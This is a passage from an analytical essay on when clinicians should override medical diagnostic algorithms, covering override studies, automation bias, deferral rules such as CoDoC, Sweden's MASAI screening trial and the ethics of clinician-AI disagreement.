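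The 104 cases also exclude some overrides. In 33 others, a doctor's first diagnosis was correct and matched the algorithm's, but three months later she gave a wrong one. Yi and colleagues attribute these changes to the ordinary inconsistency of people who read the same picture twice, which is probably right. They are still overrides, because the doctor had seen the algorithm's correct answer when she gave the wrong one. If we include all such changes, only about a quarter of the doctors' overrides were right.

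The professors changed 15 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. Yi and colleagues' counts imply that the algorithm was correct in at least 13 of the 15, so the professors cannot have been following it in those cases, although the paper suggests that it may have swayed them.

The doctors in the study had little basis for a good override. They saw only the picture the algorithm used, with no history or hearing test, and spent a median of three seconds on it. Two specialists had labelled the pictures, and the researchers dropped every picture on which the two disagreed. Those were presumably the hardest cases, where a second opinion is most useful and it is least clear who is right.

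### Videos of the gullet

In Barrett's oesophagus, the lining of the lower gullet changes, usually after years of acid reflux. The changed tissue sometimes develops into cancer, which is hard to see in its early stages. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied 22 endoscopists who judged videos of the condition with and without an algorithm that highlights suspicious areas. Pathologists had established the correct diagnosis in every case by examining tissue.

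In about 16% of 1,034 decisions, the endoscopist was wrong and the algorithm was right. Roser and colleagues say that "blind trust" in the algorithm would therefore have made about 16% more cases correct. This overstates the benefit, because endoscopists who always followed the algorithm would also have got wrong the 55 cases in which only they were right. The net gain would have been about 11 percentage points, from 74% to 85% correct.

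Altogether, the endoscopists departed from the algorithm in 220 decisions and were right in 55 of them (25%). This is close to the result for ears, but the endoscopists reached it differently. The next table includes only cases in which a clinician's unaided answer differed from the algorithm's.

| | Ear pictures | Barrett's videos |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 499 | 310 |
| Rejected the algorithm when it was wrong | about 70% | 71% |
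| Rejected the algorithm when it was right | about 15% | 64% |

The endoscopists mostly kept their own answer, almost as often when the algorithm was right as when it was wrong. The difference between 71% and 64% could easily be due to chance. They may have found it harder to tell good advice from bad. The ear doctors may also have been less attached to their first answers, which they had given three months earlier and probably forgotten. The participants in Cabitza and colleagues' experiments also mostly kept their own answers when the advice contradicted them.

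Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct answer when the algorithm agreed with them. Roser and colleagues take this as a sign that experts in particular were reluctant to trust the algorithm, but the comparison rests on only 11 decisions. Across all decisions, both groups departed from the algorithm 21% of the time, and the experts were right in 23% of those cases and the non-experts in 26%. Experience improved overrides in the ear study but made no visible difference in this one.

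When the researchers asked endoscopists why they had disregarded the algorithm, many could not give a specific reason and said its answer "did not feel right". These overrides were wrong three times out of four, whereas the neonatal nurses' unexplained alarms were confirmed when others checked them.

### Why a test set can mislead

Disease was far more common in both studies than it would be in a clinic. Just over half of the Barrett's videos showed cancer or tissue on the way to becoming cancer, and Yi and colleagues left out ears with no abnormality. This affects how often an override is right, and the effect differs between overruling a positive result and overruling a negative one.

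Suppose an algorithm flags 90% of people with a disease and 10% of those without it. In a test set of 1,000 people, half of them ill, it flags 450 ill people and 50 healthy ones. A clinician who rejects one of these flags at random has a 10% chance of being right. In a clinic where only 20 people in 1,000 are ill, it flags 18 ill people and 98 healthy ones, so a random rejection has an 84% chance of being right. Rejecting a negative result at random would be right 10% of the time in the test set, but only about 0.2% of the time in the clinic.

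So a low success rate in a test set doesn't mean that clinicians should stop rejecting positives in practice, where most positives may be false. For the same reason, a high success rate in a clinic doesn't prove skill. A missed cancer and a needless biopsy also do different amounts of harm, but neither study reports overrides of positive and negative results separately. We need that breakdown from hospitals that use an algorithm every day.

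### Clots in the lungs

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, collected such records from a large American hospital system that introduced an algorithm for detecting pulmonary embolism between 2019 and 2022. A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs. It kills more than 30% of untreated patients and fewer than 10% of treated patients. The study covers 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists, starting several years before the algorithm was introduced and ending in 2024, and includes the algorithm's output for 53,880 scans. If the algorithm finds a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows the radiologist an orange alert with the suspicious area marked.

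Radiologists rejected the algorithm's positive results on 1.74% of scans (about 940) and its negative results on 1.57% (about 850), so they diagnosed clots it had not found almost as often as they dismissed clots it had flagged. These numbers are close even though radiologists agreed, on average, with 84% of its positive results and 97% of its negative ones. The algorithm flagged only about 11% of scans, so even a small share of its negatives is a large number of patients.

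Radiologists rejected about 30% of the algorithm's positive results when it was new and about 12% by the second year, after which the rate stayed roughly level. They rejected 2% to 3% of negative results throughout.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer several explanations for the fall in the rejection rate. Radiologists may have learned from later events that the flags were usually right. They may have started checking the flags less carefully (automation bias). Or they may have worried about legal liability for dismissing a clot that the computer had marked. The first would be good for patients and the second bad, but all three would lower the rejection rate. To tell them apart, researchers could ask a panel of radiologists to read the disputed scans without seeing the algorithm's or the original radiologist's answer. If radiologists had learned which flags to trust, a larger share of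 the flags they still rejected in later years should have been false.

Radiologists also differed greatly, with some rejecting half of the positive results and others almost none. The most sceptical (those at the 95th percentile) rejected about 65% at first, 30% by the second year and about 50% by the fifth. Women rejected 12% on average and men 18%. Years of experience made no clear difference.

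Some of this spread is probably chance. Half of the radiologists read about five or fewer of these scans a month, counting only the months when they read any. A radiologist who reads five or six a month sees about seven flags a year. If every such radiologist had the same 16% chance of rejecting each flag, about 30% of them would reject none of the seven and about 9% would reject three or more. If a hospital ranked its radiologists by how often they overrode the algorithm, the ranking would therefore be partly due to chance.

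The software also recorded whether radiologists moved the cursor over the marked image. Those who did so for about a quarter of flags agreed with the algorithm most often, in 91% of cases. Those who did so for very few or for many agreed in about 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists who looked at very few ignored the alerts, while those who looked at many examined them and found faults. If so, two radiologists could override the algorithm equally often, one through inattention and the other through care.

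### Second scans

These figures don't show whether the radiologists or the algorithm were right, so the researchers tried to determine this from patients who had another scan within 30 days. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the algorithm did not find, a radiologist and the algorithm agreed that there was no clot in 54% of the second scans, agreed that there was one in 15%, and disagreed in the same way again in 31%. When a radiologist had rejected the algorithm's positive result, they agreed that there was no clot in 65% of the second scans and that there was one in 31%.

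The second scans don't prove that the radiologists were wrong in the 54% and right in the 65%. A patient whose radiologist diagnoses a clot normally receives blood-thinning drugs, and the clot may have dissolved by the second scan, so a clear scan is consistent with either a correct or a mistaken diagnosis. When a radiologist rejected the algorithm's flag, the patient would usually have gone untreated, so a clot on the second scan could be one the radiologist missed or one that formed later.

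Of 35,896 patients whose first scan the algorithm had checked, only 1,375 (3.8%) had a second scan, and the radiologist and the algorithm had agreed on most of these patients' first scans. Judging from the percentages, only about 48 were patients whose clot the radiologist alone had seen, and about 26 were patients for whom the radiologist had rejected the algorithm's flag. These patients were also unusual, because doctors seldom repeat the scan for someone who is getting better. This is the selective-labels problem again, and even the patients who were scanned twice do not have a reliable label.

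Death rates also don't show whether the overrides were right. The share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.3% before the algorithm arrived to 5.1% after, which is more than chance would explain, although Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe death rates as roughly unchanged. But the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75% over the same period, which also included the COVID-19 pandemic, so the increase in deaths is poor evidence against the algorithm or the overrides.

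### When clinicians accept wrong advice

Counting overrides leaves out cases where a clinician should have overridden the algorithm but did not. Researchers can study these cases by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, which is still under half when the suggestion was wrong. Experience helped radiologists resist wrong advice, as it helped the ear doctors choose their overrides.

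Training physicians to use AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

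The physicians given faulty advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases for those given faulty advice, compared with 90.5% for the others.

These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the physicians still put the right diagnosis first in between half and two-thirds of the faulty cases. Not all of those were overrides, since some physicians will have reached the right diagnosis without seeing the model's wrong one. Only about 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

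The trial also had no group without advice. The physicians in the comparison group received good recommendations, which presumably raised their scores. Part of the 14-point gap may therefore come from the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of believing false advice. A third group using only ordinary references would have separated the two effects.

Zwaan and colleagues have replied that bad advice from a colleague does the same. If so, the problem is how doctors take advice in general, and hospitals have long lived with it. But a mistaken colleague misleads only the few doctors who ask him, whereas a hospital's algorithm can give the same wrong answer to every doctor who sees a similar patient. Doctors may also know from years of working with their colleagues which ones to doubt, and about what.

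### Learning that an algorithm is wrong

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether clinicians would stop accepting wrong advice once they had seen enough of its results. They ran two online experiments with 223 physicians, each of whom saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

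The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whichever label they had. The physicians nevertheless gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the "high" label and 56% of those with the "low" one. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups (70 minus 20), but they gave 69.5 for the "high" patients and 51 for the "low" ones.

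The physicians had immediate feedback on every decision, but following the labels made the labels look correct. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high" patients would recover and about 14 of the 30 "low" ones, because more of the "high" patients received the drug. A physician who kept a rough tally of recoveries would conclude that the AI was right. To see otherwise, she would have had to compare only the treated patients in each group, about 70% of whom recovered under either label.

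The physicians also left only about three out of 30 "high" patients untreated on average, so they had little chance to notice that some patients recover without the drug. This may be why they overrated the drug for that group but judged its effect almost perfectly for the other. In the second experiment the drug had no effect, but the physicians still generally trusted the labels and failed to realise this.

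An experiment with an invented disease exaggerates the problem in one way, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease or the patients except the label. Trusting the label at first was reasonable, but on a ward they might have noticed a reason to doubt it. Judging the label on a ward is harder in other ways, since results come late or never and patients with different labels differ in many other respects. The physicians in the experiment had the good feedback that Kahneman and Klein ask for, but their own choices determined which patients it came from.

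### Loss of skill

A clinician who relies on an algorithm may also lose the skill she needs to override it. An endoscopist, for example, has to search the bowel herself to notice a growth that the algorithm has missed.

*Augmentation or erosion?* discusses the best-known evidence, a 2025 study of colonoscopy. The study measured how often endoscopists working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Across 1,443 procedures by 19 endoscopists, the detection rate fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards, a relative drop of about a fifth.

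The review criticises this before-and-after design. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists may have been busier. Once a clinic has AI, its staff may also leave it off mainly for certain patients, who may differ from the earlier ones. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (2026) likewise advises caution about the result, but accepts that AI may change how endoscopists behave. A fairer test would also follow, over the same months, a comparable group of endoscopists who never received the algorithm.

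In the Barrett's study, some endoscopists judged the videos first with the algorithm and then without it. They became less confident without its help, but not less accurate. This is weak evidence against a loss of skill, because they had used the algorithm for only one set of videos, whereas the clinics in the colonoscopy study had used theirs for months.

If the loss is real, how much it harms patients depends mainly on whether the algorithm is running. Suppose an endoscopist alone finds 60 of 100 adenomas, an algorithm finds 90, and their misses are independent. She would find 6 of the 10 that the algorithm misses, for a total of 96. If her own detection fell by a fifth, she would find about 5 of those 10, and the total would be about 95. Without the algorithm, she would find 48 instead of 60.

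Trainees have more to lose, because they may never acquire the skill. The junior residents in the ear study scored 86.6% with the algorithm's help and would have scored 95% by accepting every answer it gave, which would have been better for the patients in those pictures. But the professors and senior residents, whose overrides did little or no harm, had learned to read ears largely by making their own diagnoses and finding out when they were wrong. Yi and colleagues warn that regular use of such algorithms during training may keep residents from learning this way. Their study could not test this, because no resident read the pictures again without help.

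## Can it be settled in advance which cases the clinician decides?

A hospital can settle in advance who decides many of its cases if it knows how often its clinicians and its algorithm are wrong about each type of case. Under this approach, which computer scientists call deferral, a rule assigns each case to the clinician or the algorithm before either makes the final decision. Clinicians then don't have to spot the algorithm's mistakes one patient at a time, which the ear doctors and endoscopists found hard. The policies for patients with gut bleeding were rules of this kind. Agarwal and colleagues advise giving most X-rays to either a radiologist or the algorithm alone, which would also require such a rule.

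### How learning to defer works

In learning to defer, researchers fit the rule to past cases. They sort the cases into types using data that the algorithm has, such as its own score for an image, and estimate how often the clinician and the algorithm are wrong on each type. The rule then sends each new case to whichever has the lower expected loss for that type.

Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, give the usual formula, which counts all errors equally and can add a cost δ for the clinician's time. To allow for unequal harms, let *M* again be the harm of missing the disease and *F* the harm of a false alarm. The rule then sends a patient with data *x* to the clinician if:

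*M* × (clinician's misses) + *F* × (clinician's false alarms) + δ < *M* × (algorithm's misses) + *F* × (algorithm's false alarms)

Misses and false alarms are shares of all patients with data *x*. Suppose that in 1,000 X-rays with a middling score, a radiologist would miss 10 cases of disease and raise 50 false alarms, while the algorithm would miss 16 and raise 20. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, her errors are as bad as 140 false alarms and the algorithm's are as bad as 164, so these X-rays should go to her. But if her time on each X-ray counts as 0.03 of a false alarm, her total rises to 170, and they should go to the algorithm. Most research sets δ to zero, which favours the clinician.

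To estimate these rates, a hospital needs the algorithm's output, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case. The clinician must have formed her opinion without seeing the output, or it won't show how well she does alone. The true diagnosis is often the hardest to get because of the selective-labels problem.

A simpler rule would send clinicians every case in which the algorithm is unsure, but it would ignore how accurate the clinicians are. If the radiologist can't read a blurred X-ray either, sending it to her takes up her time without improving the diagnosis.

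### CoDoC

Many hospitals use algorithms that they are not allowed to alter. In 2022, researchers at Google and DeepMind published CoDoC, a system for deciding which of these algorithms' cases to leave to a clinician. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works, and *Nature Medicine* published a later version of the paper in 2023. According to DeepMind's *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, a few hundred past cases are typically enough to fit the deferral rule, and CoDoC doesn't need the medical images themselves.

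CoDoC sorts cases by the algorithm's score, *z*. We can write the clinician's advantage at each score as:

*A*(*z*) = λ[*c*₁(*z*) − *a*₁(*z*)] + (1 − λ)[*c*₀(*z*) − *a*₀(*z*)]

Here *c*₁(*z*) is the share of all ill patients who have score *z* and whom the clinician correctly calls ill, and *a*₁(*z*) is the same share for the algorithm. The terms *c*₀(*z*) and *a*₀(*z*) are the matching shares of healthy patients correctly called healthy. The hospital chooses λ, between 0 and 1, to set how much sensitivity counts compared with specificity. CoDoC sends the case to the clinician if *A*(*z*) is above zero.

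For example, suppose that 10% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones have scores in a middle band, and that the algorithm classifies them all as ill. Within this band, clinicians would correctly identify 8% of all ill patients and correctly clear 4% of all healthy ones. Compared with the algorithm, they lose 2 percentage points of sensitivity and gain 4 of specificity. With λ at 0.5, the clinicians' advantage is +1 point, so they decide the cases in the band. With λ at 0.8, it is −0.8 points, so the algorithm decides them.

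Few past patients at any one score have the disease, so raw counts vary erratically from one score to the next. Dvijotham and colleagues therefore smoothed the estimates across neighbouring scores. Smoothing made almost no difference with large datasets but worked better than raw counts with a small one.

A simulation tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had breast cancer confirmed within 39 months. Two radiologists had read each mammogram, with a third opinion if needed. For each case, CoDoC either used the algorithm's answer or left the decision to this usual procedure.

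| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Algorithm alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to favour sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to favour specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The last row is the most convincing, because CoDoC did slightly better than the radiologists on both measures while cutting the average number of readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. In their summary, the researchers report that false alarms fell by 25%, but these specificities imply a fall of about 20%. The setting that favours sensitivity is less clearly an improvement, because for every 10,000 women it would find about 5 more cancers but raise about 100 more false alarms. The researchers counted its specificity as no worse than the radiologists' because their test tolerated a drop of up to five percentage points.

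In a test at an American hospital, a weaker algorithm was still useful. Alone, it had a sensitivity of 86.7% and a specificity of 70.0%, far below the radiologists' 96.7% and 84.5%. With CoDoC choosing between the algorithm and the radiologists, sensitivity stayed at 96.7% and specificity rose to 90.9%. But the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so missing one more would have lowered sensitivity by over three points.

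The third test used chest X-rays from people in Dhaka, Bangladesh, where a radiologist or an algorithm can decide who needs a sputum test for tuberculosis. CoDoC reduced false positives for three of five commercial algorithms, but not for the two most accurate. To find out why, the researchers trained a more flexible rule on the test answers themselves, but even that hardly improved on those two algorithms. So when an algorithm is much better than the radiologists, its score may not identify any group of cases that the radiologists should decide.

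All these results come from simulations on old records. DeepMind described the settings as "hypothetical" and said it was working with partners on further evaluation. The large prospective studies in breast screening have used other software and simpler rules.

### Newer tests of deferral

Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, found no benefit from the usual form of learning to defer, in which a rule chooses between the algorithm and the radiologist for each case. They used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without an algorithm's help, and pooled the readings to represent one typical radiologist. The algorithm was right 92.0% of the time, the unaided radiologist 91.9%, and the rule 92.0%.

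The researchers then added a third option, a radiologist who sees the algorithm's output. Radiologists with this aid were right 92.3% of the time, but a rule that could choose among all three options reached 97.5% and sent only 38% of cases to a radiologist. The rule did equally well when it was based only on which abnormality was in question. Such a rule can gain from the third option only for abnormalities on which the aided radiologist is more accurate than both the algorithm and the unaided radiologist. Sun and colleagues made such abnormalities uncommon when they simulated further data to resemble these readings. A gain of five points is therefore surprising, and other groups should try to repeat it before hospitals rely on it.

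A deferral rule can also change how clinicians judge the cases it leaves to them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with cases based on patients hospitalised with acute respiratory failure. The decision tool withheld its prediction in some cases, which clinicians had instructions to assess themselves. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives. Clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. If so, their past error rates would be a poor guide to how they handle deferred cases.

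### Separate roles

A hospital can also divide the steps of a diagnosis, rather than the patients, between AI and clinicians. Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol propose this in an editorial for the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), summarised in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). They argue that adding AI to radiologists' existing work has failed because radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves".

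In Rajpurkar and Topol's "AI-first" model, the algorithm does the early work, such as summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan. In the "doctor-first" model, she interprets the scan first, and the algorithm then drafts the report and suggests follow-up. Neither model necessarily gives her a competing diagnosis to accept or reject. Their "case allocation" model is a form of deferral in which the algorithm handles some patients, a radiologist handles others, and the two share the rest. A hospital could switch between models, perhaps using AI-first overnight and doctor-first when teaching trainees. The editorial proposes this framework but does not test it, and Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy and patient outcomes.

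Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) propose a framework for clinicians who do see the algorithm's answer. The clinician should defer to the algorithm (accept its answer), scrutinise it or collaborate with it, depending on how well it performs relative to her. This would help her decide how to treat the output before she reads it. But she needs to know the relative performance for her own task and hospital, and the ear study, which included professors and junior residents, suggests that it also varies between colleagues. A published average could lead a specialist to accept answers that she should check.

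### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested on real patients a rule for dividing radiologists' work. After each screening, the image storage system randomly assigned the mammogram to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) describes the procedure and reports interim results for about 80,000 women.

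In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the images unmarked and could then see marks on suspicious areas. The software flagged about the riskiest 1% of mammograms, and radiologists were instructed to recall the women whose mammograms were flagged unless the flag was an obvious false positive.

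Radiologists made every decision to recall or clear a woman. The score determined only how many radiologists read her mammogram and what help they had. Radiologists could also take a difficult case to a consensus meeting. If the software failed to produce a score, as happened for 306 women, two radiologists read the mammogram in the usual way.

The radiologists often used their discretion, recalling only 189 of the 490 women in the riskiest group. Of those recalled, 136 had cancer. Recalling all 490 automatically would have raised total recalls in the AI group by about a third. The interim analysis came too early to show whether radiologists had wrongly cleared any of the other 301.

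| Interim results | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 39,996 | 40,024 |
| Cancers found | 244 | 203 |
| Women recalled | 861 | 817 |
| Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 |

Radiologists therefore did 44% fewer readings without finding fewer cancers. In the AI group, 30,464 women had a score of 7 or below, and screening found cancer in only six of them, about one for every 5,000 readings. MASAI did not test going further and letting the software clear these women on its own, which would remove roughly two-thirds of the remaining readings but could miss those six cancers.

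The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. This number is a better test of safety than the number of cancers found at screening, because it includes cancers that screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

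The researchers had decided in advance that AI support would count as no worse if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The confidence interval extends to an 18% increase, so the result narrowly met this standard, but it does not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases", citing 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the study "was not powered to show superiority".

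Sensitivity was higher with AI support (80.5% against 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The sensitivities and the numbers of interval cancers imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and about 262 without it. AI support led to about 76 more cancers being found but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may have helped some women, but others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them.

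MASAI tested the whole procedure, so we can't tell from it how much the rule contributed. The rule accounts for most of the reduction in readings, since most women had one reader instead of two. The marks and scores may have helped radiologists find the additional cancers, and a hospital could provide those without reducing the number of readers. The radiologists were also mostly experienced and worked at one centre with one type of mammography machine. Even so, Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to use AI-supported screening.

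In another study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the algorithm's result, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. If the algorithm's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. A single radiologist therefore could not dismiss the algorithm's warning, but people still made the final decision.

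### When conditions change

A deferral rule depends on the error rates of both the algorithm and the clinicians, and either can change. A new scanner can make the algorithm less accurate, and radiologists can lose skill or leave. Dvijotham and colleagues tested their mammography algorithm at an American centre whose patients it had not trained on, and it was less accurate there. After they refitted the deferral rule with 8,783 local cases, including 139 cancers, CoDoC again outperformed both the algorithm and the single radiologist who normally read each scan. They say that 40 local cases were enough for an improvement.

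This is a good reply to the objection if the hospital knows that conditions have changed and has local cases with confirmed diagnoses. It doesn't justify using another hospital's rule unchanged. Refitting is also slow when diagnoses take a long time to confirm, as with the British mammography data, which needed 39 months of follow-up.

Mistakes are harder to notice if the algorithm clears patients whom no clinician sees. Suppose it clears 20,000 patients a year and misses the disease in 1 in 1,000 of them. If a new scanner then tripled that rate, the algorithm would miss 60 patients a year instead of 20. Clinicians who checked a random 1,000 of the cleared patients would expect to find three misses instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hospitals would often notice the problem sooner by tracking the share of patients whom the algorithm flags. That share was far too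 high when Google's system ran at the two London services.

A hospital can also send clinicians any case that seems unlike the algorithm's training data. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compared learned deferral with measures of the algorithm's uncertainty, on data like the training data and on data from elsewhere, and found the uncertainty measures a promising alternative. These measures don't include clinicians' accuracy, but that may matter less than caution when nobody yet knows how well the algorithm or the clinicians will perform on the new cases.

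### Facts that the rule cannot foresee

A rule for dividing cases between clinician and algorithm, if fitted to recorded data, cannot allow for a broken-leg case, in which the deciding fact is missing from the record. For example, if the rule sends a boy with stomach pain to the algorithm, and his record does not show that his appendix has been removed, there may be no clinician there to notice the scar. Case-by-case overriding at least gives a clinician the chance to notice it.

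Pugnana and colleagues show that choosing between clinician and algorithm can waste information even without such a rare fact. In a simplified version of their example, a patient has one of four equally likely diseases. The algorithm has only the patient's vital signs, which narrow the possibilities to two. The doctor has only the patient's history, which narrows them to a different pair, with one disease in common. Each must guess between two diseases, so each is right half the time. Any rule that uses the vital signs to choose between the doctor and the algorithm is also right half the time, although someone with both the vital signs and the history could always identify the disease.

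One proposal is "learning to ask", which uses a rule to determine when to ask the clinician for a fact and a second model to combine that fact with the recorded data. Because the clinician's time is limited, she is asked only when her answer is expected to reduce error enough. But someone has to know which fact to ask for, so this works better for a patient's history than for a fact that nobody expected.

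*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tested language models that could diagnose a synthetic case, ask for more information or hand the case to a clinician. The study had no clinically validated standard for when a handover was right, so it counted handovers as making no decision rather than as correct actions. Without such a standard, a model could look safe by handing over nearly everything, which would delay care and add to clinicians' work.

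In MASAI, a radiologist read every mammogram and knew about symptoms that women had reported, so the rule left room for side information. Among women with scores of 1 to 9, symptoms such as a lump accounted for 114 of the 440 recalls. If the software were allowed to clear these women, hospitals would need another way to act on such reports, such as sending every woman with a lump to a radiologist whatever her score. Hospitals can add exceptions like this for facts they know to ask about. A rule is therefore safer in screening, where most patients have no symptoms and the important facts are few, than in an emergency department.

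### Clinicians who see only hard cases

If an algorithm handles all the routine cases, clinicians may lose their sense of what normal looks like. In MASAI's AI group, screening found cancer in about one in 164 women overall but in one in 14 of those with a score of 10. A radiologist who read only the second group would see cancer much more often and far fewer healthy breasts. She might start to recall too many women, or lose the practice she needs to recognise harmless variation. The rule would then rest on out-of-date error rates, because researchers measured her accuracy when she still read everything.

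MASAI doesn't show whether this would happen, since its radiologists continued to read low-risk mammograms. Lång and colleagues did expect the risk score to affect the radiologists' judgement. They hoped radiologists would raise fewer false alarms when they knew a woman's risk was low and miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high. That may be useful if the score is accurate, but it also means radiologists' standards can shift with the cases they expect to see.

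A hospital could keep some ordinary cases in each radiologist's workload. If, for every mammogram with a score of 10, it added one chosen at random from the rest, she would see cancer in about one in 28 of the mammograms she read. Of the roughly 37,000 women with lower scores or no score, about 34,000 would still need no radiologist. The random mammograms would also help check the algorithm, as long as the radiologist did not know which ones they were.

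## Who is responsible when the clinician and the algorithm disagree?

Even if a hospital assigns most cases in advance to either clinicians or an algorithm, some clinicians will still disagree with the algorithm's answer. Someone then has to choose between them, explain the choice to the patient and perhaps defend it in court. Knowing which is more accurate is not enough, because the right treatment also depends on what the patient wants, and a court may blame a doctor for a decision that was reasonable when she made it.

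*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) discusses an imaginary case. A 75-year-old patient arrives at an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast pulse. A scan shows a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. The patient has kidney disease and has bled from the gut before, so blood thinners are risky, and guidelines are unclear on whether to treat such a small clot. An algorithm that performs about as well as doctors recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would give no drug and watch the patient closely.

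Other researchers have proposed that the doctor should defer to the algorithm, that she should overrule it, or that a second doctor should decide. Pozzi and colleagues think each proposal can be right in some situations but none works as a general rule.

### Deferring to the algorithm

According to Pozzi and colleagues, Bjerring and Busch (2021) argue that a doctor who wants to believe what is most likely true should adopt the verdict of a superior algorithm. Bjerring and Busch worry that this conflicts with patient-centred medicine. They accept that a doctor's experience may sometimes excuse her from following the algorithm, but expect her to justify each exception.

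Grote and Berens (2020) consider a harder case, in which neither the clinician nor the algorithm is clearly better. A dermatologist and an algorithm classify the same skin lesion differently and are about equally confident. If the algorithm were a peer, meaning a colleague with the same evidence and skill, many philosophers would say the dermatologist should become less sure of her answer. But she cannot find out how an opaque algorithm reached its answer, so she does not know how much weight to give it. Grote and Berens suggest that deferring "would seem like a reasonable choice", because developers have probably trained and tested the algorithm on the opinions of several experts.

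That reason is weak because an algorithm trained on experts' opinions may still rely on a shortcut, and its confidence means little if it is poorly calibrated. As Durán and Jongsma argued, the dermatologist can check how often the algorithm has been right at a given level of confidence without knowing how it works. This lets her judge its reliability in general, but because the algorithm is opaque, she can't find out which features of this lesion it relied on. Asking a colleague that question might reveal a mistake.

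Even if the dermatologist and the algorithm were peers, she would not necessarily have to defer. Suppose that each detects 80% of cancers and clears 80% of harmless lesions, and that their mistakes are independent. A positive diagnosis then multiplies the odds of cancer by 4 and a negative one divides them by 4, so the two cancel out. If 15% of such lesions are cancerous, the probability of cancer is still 15% after they disagree. If the threshold for a biopsy is 10%, the patient should have one, whether the dermatologist or the algorithm classified the lesion as cancerous.

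Pozzi and colleagues object that researchers often exaggerate how accurate medical AI is. This objection is weaker now that language models have outscored doctors at diagnosis from hospital records. Their stronger objection is that choosing a treatment also involves weighing risks and listening to the patient. They add that a doctor who treats a source as an authority stops looking at other evidence. An algorithm's output should usually be one piece of evidence among several, since few algorithms have access to everything relevant to a patient's care.

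### Overruling it, or asking a second doctor

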